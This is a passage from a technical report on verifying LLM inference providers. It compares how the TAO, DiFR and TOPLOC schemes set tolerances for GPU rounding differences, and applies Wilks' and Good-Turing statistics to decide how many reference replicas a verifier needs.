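In this example, the gap is 12.3875 − 12.3000 = 0.0875. If the provider and verifier pick the same token, the gap is zero. If the verifier's sampling rules exclude the provider's token, the gap is infinite, and the team replaces it with a fixed maximum. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens.

The team tested three models on five honest setups. Four setups used vLLM, on one H200, four H200s, one A100 and four A100s, and the fifth used the Transformers library on one H200. Each setup generated answers to 2,000 chatbot prompts in BF16, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The verifier always used vLLM on one H200 and processed the finished answers in prefill.

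Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens matched. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B matched on about 99% of tokens in every honest setup, but the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B did not exceed 98% in some setups. The percentage needs a baseline because many positions in a text have only one plausible next token. Even when the provider used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, depending on the model.

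The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last three rows are deliberate misconfigurations, which all ran on one H200 with vLLM. The percentiles leave out tokens with an infinite gap.

| Provider's setup | Tokens that match | 99th percentile of the gap | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM (same as the verifier) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 98% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
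| Four A100s, vLLM | 98% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| One A100, vLLM | 97% | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| One H200, Transformers | 95% | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Stored keys and values in FP8 | 96% | 0.52 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 | 3.07 |

Among the vLLM setups, four A100s gave almost the same figures as four H200s, and only the single A100 differed much. Going from one A100 to four brought the provider's results closer to the verifier's, even though the verifier used a single GPU. The team attributes the wide range among these setups to differences between A100s and H200s, but the A100's arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. A likelier cause seems to be a kernel that vLLM picks only for this model on a single A100, and its effect could grow when small differences send tokens to other experts. The team says it can't tell whether the model's architecture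 or the software is responsible.

The Transformers run produced about 29% more tokens than the matching vLLM run, from what should have been the same prompts. Rounding might lengthen some answers and shorten others, but it is unlikely to make them so much longer overall, and the other two models showed no such difference. A different setting or a bug may therefore account for part of the discrepancy that was treated as honest.

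For the 8B models, the gap was similar across all five setups, with a 99.9th percentile of 0.21 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B and 0.12 to 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was no smaller when the provider used the same setup as the verifier. Generating in decode and checking in prefill probably changes the rounding enough that also changing the GPU makes little further difference.

### Testing a setup outside the pool

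Karvonen and colleagues used half of their tokens to set limits and the other half to test them. Both halves came from the same setups. They often came from the same answers too, because the team split the data by token rather than by answer. Good results on the second half therefore don't show how well the limits would work for a new setup.

Their published figures do allow a rough test of this kind. If we leave out any one of the five setups for Qwen3-8B, its 99.9th percentile is within about 10% of the others. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, if we leave out the single A100 and look only at the other vLLM setups, the largest 99.9th percentile is 0.75. The single A100 has 4.02, more than five times as much. A safety factor of 3 like *TAO*'s would have been ample for the smaller model and too small for the larger one. (The two schemes measure different things, so this doesn't show that *TAO*'s own factor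 is too small.)

The team also tried DiFR on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. It compared about 500,000 tokens from each service with local runs in BF16 and in three compressed versions. Groq's result fell between BF16 and BF16 with an FP8 cache, which the team considers consistent with Groq's advertised near-BF16 service. SiliconFlow's result was close to FP8, as advertised. The other three services differed more. The team found that two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

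This test was more realistic because the team didn't control the hardware or software. But nobody outside the companies knows what they ran, so the team can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the results.

### One tolerance for every model

Ong and colleagues compare hidden states. For selected tokens, the provider stores a compact encoding of the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the last hidden layer. The verifier recomputes the layer and checks how well its numbers agree with the stored ones.

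The honest runs covered three hardware setups (an A100, one RTX 4090 and two RTX 4090s) and three attention kernels. The kernels were worth including because Cankaya's measurements suggest that the attention implementation can matter more than the type of GPU. The team set its tolerances from the worst cases in these tests and used the same ones for every model. It later added a 70-billion-parameter model but doesn't report testing on any other type of GPU.

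A single tolerance for all models doesn't have to be recalibrated when a new model appears, but it has to be wide enough for the noisiest one. In DiFR's tests, the 99.9th percentile of the gap on a single A100 was 0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.02 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A tolerance on that measure that accepted honest results from Qwen3-30B-A3B would be more than 30 times as wide as necessary for Llama 3.1 8B.

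Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single tolerance fails to detect small deviations such as quantization, and Ong and colleagues themselves found only a thin margin for FP8. The problem seems to be the tolerance more than the numbers the provider stores. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens when they used the same kind of data but fitted a limit to each model.

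TOPLOC is already used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* describes training a reasoning model with answers generated on computers that the organizers don't control. Validators check the answers with TOPLOC, and contributors receive rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. A false alarm therefore costs an honest contributor money, and contributors may own GPUs that weren't used in the calibration. The organizers of such a project could log the distances by GPU type, which would give them honest results from far more setups than any of the three teams used.

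### What the three teams varied

| | *TAO* | Karvonen and colleagues (DiFR) | Ong and colleagues (TOPLOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU types | four | two | two |
| Other factors varied | none | tensor parallelism, inference engine | number of GPUs, attention kernel |
| What they compared | output of every operation | gap for each generated token | largest values in the last hidden layer |
| How they set the limit | largest of all comparisons, times 3 | from the pooled scores of honest setups | from the worst cases, for all models |
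| Test on a GPU type left out | none | none | none reported |

The wide differences among these tolerances are weak evidence of which scheme is more accurate. *TAO* used FP32 and deterministic settings, which removed much of the discrepancy before measurement. Karvonen and colleagues used BF16 and ordinary vLLM, a setup closer to a commercial service. Neither team deliberately varied the batch size or the CUDA version, although either can change the results of a forward pass. A provider could therefore follow the specification on an approved GPU and still run a setup that the calibration didn't cover.

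### The price of pooling

Pooling means treating every permitted setup as equally honest and choosing one limit that accepts them all. Karvonen and colleagues compared three pools for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows which misconfigurations they could reliably detect with up to 10,000 tokens while keeping false alarms at 1% or less.

| Honest setups in the pool | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
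|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 with vLLM, same as the verifier | yes | yes | yes |
| All four vLLM setups | yes | yes | no |
| All four, plus Transformers | yes | difficult | no |

Each pool accepts more honest providers than the one above it and catches fewer deviations.

More data doesn't necessarily solve this. If the verifier averages the gap over $n$ tokens from setup $c$, the result is roughly

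$$S_n \approx \mu_c + \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{n}}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\mu_c$ is the setup's long-run average, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation for single tokens and $\varepsilon$ is random with a standard deviation of 1. A larger $n$ shrinks the random part but leaves $\mu_c$ unchanged. A dishonest provider whose average is below that of the noisiest honest setup can't be separated from the pool this way, however many tokens the verifier checks.

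The results for the temperature change fit this explanation. The team measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the misconfigured provider scores higher than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the higher temperature raised the provider's average score above three of the honest setups but not above the single A100, the AUC should settle near 0.75. The team measured 0.77 with 10,000 tokens. When it considered only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, detection was no better than chance, as we would expect if the top quarter of honest scores came from the single A100.

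Combining the gaps differently can recover some of the lost sensitivity. The pooled verifier also missed a simulated bug that made the provider pick one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time, but counting only the most extreme gaps made this bug detectable again.

Adding a setup doesn't always carry a price. Suppose $q_c$ is the limit that setup $c$ would need on its own, and the verifier uses the largest limit in the pool $P$:

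$$\tau = \max_{c \in P} q_c$$

A new setup raises $\tau$ only if it is noisier than all the others. Pooling therefore barely raised $\tau$ for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, whose five setups all had about the same spread.

When a noisy setup does raise the limit, the extra room goes to dishonest providers on quieter setups. If a deviation of size $b$ is independent of the rounding error, it passes as long as

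$$b \le \sqrt{\tau^2 - q_c^2}$$

With a pooled limit of 3%, a provider whose own setup needs only 1% can hide a deviation of about 2.8%, while a provider on the noisiest setup needs the full 3% and has no room to hide one. The misconfigured providers in DiFR's tests had room to hide a deviation because they all used the verifier's own setup and had very little rounding error.

A limit based on pooled results can also put all the false alarms on one setup, as in the earlier example of GPU types A and B. With four equally common setups and an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, users of the noisiest setup could face a rate of 4%. *TAO* avoids this by taking the maximum, but this allows a single odd setup to determine the limit for everyone.

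The same trade-off appears when the verifier compares hidden states. In DiFR's second method, the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of them. To detect an FP8 cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, the verifier needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s and 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when the honest provider used an A100.

In FP32, a generous limit can sacrifice much less security. *TAO* tested whether an attacker could change the next token that Qwen3-8B would choose by altering intermediate numbers without exceeding the limits. For the easiest targets, the attack closed an average of 4.2% of the gap in scores between the original token and the target, and 11% with limits three times as wide. None of the 1,250 attempts changed the token.

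Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a verifier could skip pooling and treat the deviation caused by a deliberate disturbance, such as an FP8 cache, as the largest acceptable one. This is simple, but it doesn't measure the honest spread. For Qwen3-8B, the FP8 cache's 99.9th percentile is about six times that of any honest setup, so the limit would be too loose. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it is less than half that of the single A100, so a limit set there could reject an honest provider.

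A verifier could instead ask the provider to name its setup, then apply only that setup's limit. Dishonest providers would then have a reason to name the noisiest setup on the list. The verifier could check the claim by re-running a few requests on the named setup. An honest provider's results should be closer to these re-runs than to re-runs on other machines. This check works only if the verifier has access to every type of GPU it permits.

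## How many reference replicas a verifier needs

*TAO* set its limits by measuring differences across four types of GPU and multiplying the largest ones by 3. Karvonen and colleagues used five setups. Neither team calculated how many setups a verifier needs, which depends on what the verifier wants to claim about setups it hasn't tried.

### What counts as one replica

Suppose the verifier runs a fixed list of inputs on its own reference setup. It then runs the same inputs on another honest setup and summarizes the discrepancies between the two runs in a single score, such as their 99th percentile. The second run is one replica and gives one score, however long the list of inputs.

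It is tempting to count inputs instead. But all inputs on one setup pass through the same kernels and circuits, so their discrepancies tend to resemble each other. Suppose that part of each discrepancy depends only on the setup, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and the rest varies independently from input to input, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The average over $n$ setups with $m$ inputs each then has a variance of

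$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

More inputs shrink only the second term. Write $r = \sigma_s^2 / (\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2)$ for the share of the variance that comes from the setup, which is also the correlation between two inputs on the same setup. The whole data set is worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent observations of the average discrepancy. With four setups, 1,000 inputs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 4,000 / 500.5, or about 8. A million inputs per setup would also give 8, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $n/r$.

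Even the 8 applies only to the average. The verifier has only four scores for estimating how far out an untried setup might lie.

The correlation $r$ depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five setups tested by Karvonen and colleagues had nearly the same spread, so $r$ may be close to zero, and each extra input would then count almost as much as an independent sample. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the single A100 was far noisier than the other vLLM setups, and running more inputs on those other setups would not have revealed this.

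Comparing every pair of GPUs doesn't create new setups either. Four GPUs make six pairs, but three differences determine the other three. For example,

$$f_A - f_D = (f_A - f_B) + (f_B - f_C) + (f_C - f_D)$$

If D is the odd one out, half of the six pairs look unusual although only one GPU is.

Treating pairs of answers as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, Alimoğlu (2026) collected three answers to each of 15 questions from a language model and compared the 45 pairs of answers to the same question. One pair exceeded the limit. If the pairs were independent, the false-alarm rate would lie between 0.4% and 11.6%. Counting each question once widens the range to between 1.2% and 29.8%.

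Repeated runs on one setup usually give the same bits, so they add no information. But if the verifier draws setups at random from those in honest use and draws the same one twice, both draws count, because they are evidence that the setup is common. The verifier only has to run that setup once and can reuse the score, so 59 draws may require far fewer than 59 runs.

### What the largest score covers

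Assume that the verifier draws setups independently, each with a probability equal to its share of honest work. It uses the largest of its $n$ scores as the limit. Let $t_p$ be the score that covers a share $p$ of honest work. The limit ends up below $t_p$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $p^n$ at most. The limit therefore covers at least a share $p$ with confidence

$$1 - p^n$$

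To be 95% confident of covering 95% of honest re-runs, the verifier needs enough replicas $n$ that $0.95^n \le 0.05$, which means at least 59. Covering 99% with the same confidence takes 299. The four types of GPU in *TAO* would have given only 19% confidence of covering 95%, even if they had been random draws from honest use.

| Replicas | Share covered with 95% confidence | Confidence of covering 95% | Chance that the next setup exceeds all of them |
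|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 19% | 20% |
| 10 | 74% | 40% | 9% |
| 30 | 90% | 79% | 3.2% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out this method in the 1940s. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, he was the first to set satisfactory limits without knowing the distribution, and Herbert Robbins later proved that only limits taken from the ranked observations work without that knowledge. Engineers use Wilks' formula when each observation is expensive. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same sample sizes, 59 and 299.

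The last column comes from a simpler argument. If the next setup comes from the same population, then each of the $n + 1$ scores is equally likely to be the largest. The new one therefore exceeds all the others with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

and ties make it less likely. A verifier that wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the next honest setup needs 19 replicas.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting reliable error bars on machine-learning predictions, uses the same argument. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) connects it to Wilks' formula. The $1/(n+1)$ rule is an average over all the sets of replicas the verifier might have drawn, whereas Wilks' formula bounds the chance of drawing a set whose limit covers too little honest work. With four replicas, the limit covers 80% of honest work on average,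 but one verifier in 20 would get a limit that covers less than 47%.

*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that the coverage follows a beta distribution however the scores are distributed, so a verifier can use this result despite having no theory of what the scores should look like. Setups in one equivalence class always tie, and Hulsman proves that tied scores can only improve the coverage.

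Repeating Wilks' method from the start may well give a higher limit, a weakness that *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* points out for nuclear reactors. If two verifiers each draw 59 setups, either is equally likely to get the higher limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated 1,000 sets of 59 runs. The largest value covered 95% of the distribution in about 940 sets, close to the expected 952, and the limit was too low in the other 60 or so. A provider could therefore pass with one verifier and fail with another on the same honest result. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on one shared set of replicas.

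The verifier could also use the second-largest score, which varies less and is not thrown off by a single odd setup. This takes 93 replicas for the same 95% guarantee. With 59 to 92 replicas, the verifier must use the largest score, and the confidence exceeds the 95% target, reaching 97% with 70 replicas, for example. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes this excess confidence as the main limitation of Wilks' method, because the limits are often wider than necessary.

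How the verifier draws its setups matters more than these refinements. Fifty-nine machines from one cloud company may all run the same software image, which makes them closer to one draw than to 59. If a verifier buys one GPU of each type, the sample isn't random and the formulas don't apply. A better method is to pick past requests at random from honest providers' logs and copy the setup that served each one.

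Even a perfect random sample can miss rare setups. A setup that does 1% of honest work has a 55% chance of not appearing in 59 draws. If it is noisier than the rest, most of its results could fail while the 95% coverage guarantee still holds. If the specification allows only 20 setups, the verifier can avoid the problem by running all 20.

### Assuming a normal distribution

Few verifiers can afford 59 different setups. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the verifier could work with fewer by setting the limit at

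$$\bar{x} + k\,s$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation and $k$ is a tolerance factor from a published table. The factor allows for the fact that a few scores give only a rough idea of the true average and standard deviation. Tables from Iowa State University (2015) give the following factors for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The last column applies them to invented scores with an average of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.42%.

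| Replicas | Factor $k$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.144 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 2.911 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 2.220 | 3.4% |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 3.2% |

The tables also list larger factors (6.341 for four replicas) for two-sided limits. A verifier doesn't need those, because it has no reason to reject a result for being too close to its own.

So if the assumption holds, four replicas give the same guarantee as 59 would without it, but the limit is almost 50% wider than the ideal one. With ten replicas, the limit is much closer to the ideal.

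But four scores can't show whether the assumption holds, and Karvonen and colleagues' results for Qwen3-30B-A3B give good reason to doubt it. On three of their vLLM setups (one H200, four H200s and four A100s), the 99.9th percentile of the score gap was 0.01, 0.72 and 0.75. The average is 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so with the three-replica factor of 7.656, the limit would be 3.70. The value for a single A100 was 4.02, so a verifier would have rejected this honest setup even with a limit almost five times the largest of the other three values.

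Clusters can cause the opposite problem by making the standard deviation zero. In Cankaya's comparison of seven GPU products, the two H100 versions and the H200 gave identical results, so a verifier with an L40S would measure a distance of 0.456 to each. The limit would then be 0.456 regardless of the factor multiplying the standard deviation, and an honest run on the A40, at 0.576, would fail. Wilks' method would set the same limit, but with three replicas it would give only 14% confidence instead of 95%.

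### Outputs that no replica has produced

If results fall into equivalence classes, the verifier can also estimate how much honest work belongs to classes it hasn't seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this kind of estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. None of the verification schemes above uses it, but it fits their problem well.

The verifier draws $n$ setups from honest use, computes a hash of each setup's results on the whole list of inputs and counts the hashes that occur only once. If there are $N_1$ of these, the estimated share of honest work with an unseen output is

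$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 8 of 20 replicas gave an output that no other replica produced, the estimate is 40%.

This works because any of the 20 replicas could have been the last one drawn. For 8 of them, the output doesn't occur among the other 19, so it would have been new to the verifier. That share, 40%, is a fair estimate of how often the next replica will produce a new output. With only 20 replicas the estimate is rough, and the true rate could easily be 20% or 60%.

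In Cankaya's test, the A40 and the L40S each gave an output that no other product gave, so the estimate for his seven products is 2/7, or 29%. Schlögl and colleagues' 11 GPU machines formed ten classes for their largest classifier, nine of them with a single member, so the estimate is 9/11, or 82%. Neither study sampled GPUs in proportion to their use, so the figures only show how much the estimate can vary from one model to another.

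Some classes may remain unseen even when the estimate is zero. A class that accounts for 5% of honest work has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 draws. A verifier can also miss differences if the list of inputs contains only long prompts, because two setups with different batch sizes may give the same hash on that list but differ on a short prompt.

For a verifier who requires exact matches, 40% unseen means that about 40% of honest results may fail. This may not be a problem for a verifier who uses a tolerance. The distances between Cankaya's four classes were all between 0.45 and 0.58, so a verifier who had seen three of them could have roughly estimated the distance to the fourth. If other models behave the same way, a verifier could set a tolerance after seeing only a few of the classes.

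### When the provider declares its setup

A verifier can avoid most of this sampling if the provider records which setup produced each result. If the verifier replays the request on that setup and no kernel uses floating-point atomics, an honest result matches exactly. A single matching replica is then enough, because a different computation is very unlikely to reproduce every bit of a long list of numbers. (A setup in the same equivalence class would, so a match can't distinguish an H100 from an H200.)

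If a re-run doesn't match the provider's result, the verifier should repeat it on a second machine with the same GPU model before accusing the provider of cheating. The mismatch could also mean that the provider logged the wrong library version or that one of the machines is faulty.

The provider can store a hash of a single set of numbers, such as the last layer's hidden state at the last token, which depends on nearly everything computed before it. The hash takes very little space, but the verifier can only use it to check for an exact match. If two hashes differ, the verifier can't tell whether the hidden states differed by 0.1% or 50%.

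Replaying on another type of GPU loses most of the benefit, because the difference between the GPUs hides smaller differences. When Cankaya replayed an A100's results on an H100, using a different 4-bit format (AWQ instead of GPTQ) raised the distance between their results to more than 20 times its normal value. A different batch size raised it to only 1.08 times the normal value in prefill and 1.03 times in decode. Even a verifier who also used an A100 couldn't detect a false batch size by replaying generated text in prefill, so the replica has to use decode where the provider did.

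This would seem to require a machine of every permitted type. Cankaya's answer is his emulator, which copies each step at which the GPU rounds a number:

- For matrix products, it lines up the products as the GPU's tensor cores do, cuts off the same digits and adds the blocks in the same order. Cankaya's catalogue of cuBLAS kernels tells it which order to use.
- For exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, it looks up the outputs that Cankaya recorded from real GPUs. The table for exponentials alone takes up 4 GB.
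- Wherever the GPU would write a number to memory in BF16, the emulator rounds it to BF16 too. It also copies the compiler's merged multiply-and-add instructions.

Cankaya compared the emulator with real GPUs on Qwen 3 4B. For the feed-forward block, every bit matched on an A100, L40, L40S and H100 running CUTLASS kernels, with texts of up to 8,000 tokens. For the attention block, he found no differences among 71 million intermediate numbers on an A100. Every bit also matched when he ran the whole 36-layer model on an A100 with texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

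The 71 million matching numbers are strong evidence, since an error in a rounding rule should show up in many places at once. They are not 71 million independent tests, though, because they come from one block on one GPU.

A verifier could use the emulator to check a declared setup without owning the GPU, but the emulator has limits. It covers only inference on NVIDIA GPUs, and it can't reproduce the proprietary nvjet kernels that cuBLAS sometimes uses for short texts on an H100. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya read the code of one and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks. Someone also has to extend it whenever a new GPU, attention kernel or library version changes the rounding.

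### Replicas and audited records

The number of replicas is not the number of past results that the verifier checks. Replicas show how far honest results can differ. Audited records show whether the provider reported its work truthfully. If a share $p$ of all records is false and the verifier checks $k$ records at random, it finds at least one false record with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The formula looks like Wilks' because both describe the chance that a whole sample misses something. Cankaya calculates that a verifier who checks 3,200 records has a 0.96 probability of catching a provider who misreports 0.1% of its work. Catching misreporting of 0.01% with the same probability would take 32,000 records. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

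The calculation assumes that the verifier catches every false record it checks and never rejects an honest one. This is nearly true of exact matching but not of matching within a tolerance. Suppose that with a given tolerance, the verifier accepts 90% of false records and rejects 1% of honest ones. About three of the 3,200 records are false, so the verifier has a 27% chance of catching at least one, and it also gets about 32 false alarms. Checking more records would increase detections and false alarms in the same proportion. To improve the ratio, the verifier needs a better tolerance, which requires more replicas or declared setups.

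Records can come in clusters, as inputs do. Cankaya's 3,200 records are 50 batches of 64 requests. They give the verifier 3,200 chances to catch a provider that misreports scattered requests, but only 50 chances to catch one that misreports whole batches. If the provider hides extra requests in 0.1% of batches, for instance, the verifier has only a 5% chance of finding a false batch. It should therefore take its requests from many different batches.

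The audit itself takes little compute. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 6,000 tokens per request, Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could do the plain arithmetic for 3,200 requests in a day. He expects the emulator to need at least ten times as much compute.

### Evidence from AI workflows

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size* appears to give a number for how many replicas a verifier needs. Alimoğlu re-ran a language-model step in a larger workflow $k$ times and used a standard text-similarity model to measure how far in meaning the provider's claimed answer was from each new answer. The verifier accepts the claim if the median distance is below a limit.

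With a fixed limit of 0.608, the verifier accepted all 15 honest answers whether it re-executed once, three times or five times. But it caught 3 of 29 invented answers with one re-execution, and 2 of 29 with five. More re-executions didn't help because they only make the estimate of the median distance more precise, and for most invented answers that distance was below the limit. Honest answers typically differed by 0.088, so the limit was about seven times as wide as a typical question needed.

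Alimoğlu then calculated a separate limit for each question from the re-executions themselves. If $D$ is the list of distances between all pairs of re-executions, the limit is

$$\mu(D) + \sigma(D)$$

the average distance plus one standard deviation. With five re-executions, this caught 19 of the 29 invented answers and still accepted all 15 honest ones. With three, it accepted only 12 of the 15, because three distances give a poor estimate of the spread.

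The result about the fixed limit also applies to rounding differences. A single limit for all setups has to be high enough for the noisiest one, and running more replicas on quieter setups doesn't lower it.

Alimoğlu's figure of five re-executions does not apply to a forward pass with fixed tokens. Alimoğlu's model picks tokens at random and gives a different answer each time, so each re-execution on the same system is a new observation. With fixed tokens, five re-executions on one setup give the same bits, so all the distances in $D$ are zero, the limit is zero, and every honest provider in another equivalence class fails. Even for workflows, the evidence for five is weak, because 15 acceptances out of 15 are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

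The rule could still work if each re-execution used a different setup. We can test this on Cankaya's four classes of GPU by treating each in turn as the provider and the other three as replicas. With the A100, H100 and L40S as replicas, the distances between them are 0.526, 0.450 and 0.456, which gives a limit of 0.512. An honest provider on an A40 is 0.496, 0.549 and 0.576 away from these replicas. The median, 0.549, is above the limit, so the verifier would reject an honest result. The other three classes pass. One false alarm in four is about as bad as Alimoğlu's 3 in 15 with the same number of re-executions.

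Alimoğlu also built an attacker who knew the rule. The fixed limit caught none of the attacker's 15 answers, while the separate limits caught 11. The separate limits were usually stricter, and the attacker couldn't predict them exactly because the verifier re-executed only after the attacker had committed to an answer. Choosing reference setups after the provider has committed would also help against cheating the size of rounding differences, but probably less, because an attacker with access to the permitted GPUs could work out in advance what each setup will produce.

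### A plan for 100 replicas

Suppose a verifier can afford 100 replicas, and that preparing a setup takes an hour of machine time and running one input takes a second. If the correlation within a setup is $r$, the cheapest way to measure the average discrepancy to a given precision is to use

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{time per setup}}{\text{time per input}} \cdot \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

inputs on each setup. With $r = 0.5$ this is 60. The score here depends on the largest discrepancies, which are harder to measure than the average, so 200 inputs would be safer. They add only about three minutes per setup. The list should include short and long prompts, because batch size matters more for short ones.

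The verifier could divide the 100 replicas like this:

| Purpose | Replicas |
|---|---|
| Random draws from honest use, to set the limit | 59 |
| A type of GPU that the draws did not include | 11 |
| Reserve for the next GPU or library release | 30 |

The verifier should run each setup twice, in separate processes, to catch differences caused by atomic additions and autotuners. The two runs count as one replica. The verifier then takes the largest of the 59 scores as the limit and uses the hashes to estimate how much honest work has an output it hasn't seen. If some of the 59 draws repeat a setup, it can use the time saved to run permitted setups that weren't drawn. Including their scores in the maximum can only increase the coverage.

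Before using the limit, the verifier should test it on setups that weren't used to set it. It can start with its existing data, by leaving out each type of GPU in turn. The 11 replicas on a new type of GPU are a harder test, and should cover different batch sizes and parallel layouts. If all 11 pass, and the verifier chose their setups at random, it can be 95% confident that the limit covers at least 76% of the setups on that type. If several fail, a separate limit for that type would be better than a wider limit for all types.

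The limit loses its guarantee when providers change their equipment. If 30% of honest work moves to a new GPU, the old limit is guaranteed to cover only 95% of the remaining 70%, or about two-thirds of the total. A library update may need no new replicas. The verifier can run its inputs on one machine of each GPU type before and after the update, and if the hashes match, it can keep the old scores. If they differ, the verifier can use up its reserve on 29 new draws from the updated setups, which are enough to cover 90% of those setups with 95% confidence.

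For training, each replica would re-execute the agreed number of steps between two checkpoints, because the spread after one step doesn't predict the spread after many. For a large model, this would take far more than an hour per replica, and 59 replicas may be too expensive. A verifier that can afford only ten is better off requiring providers to declare their setups and spending the money on one machine of each permitted type.
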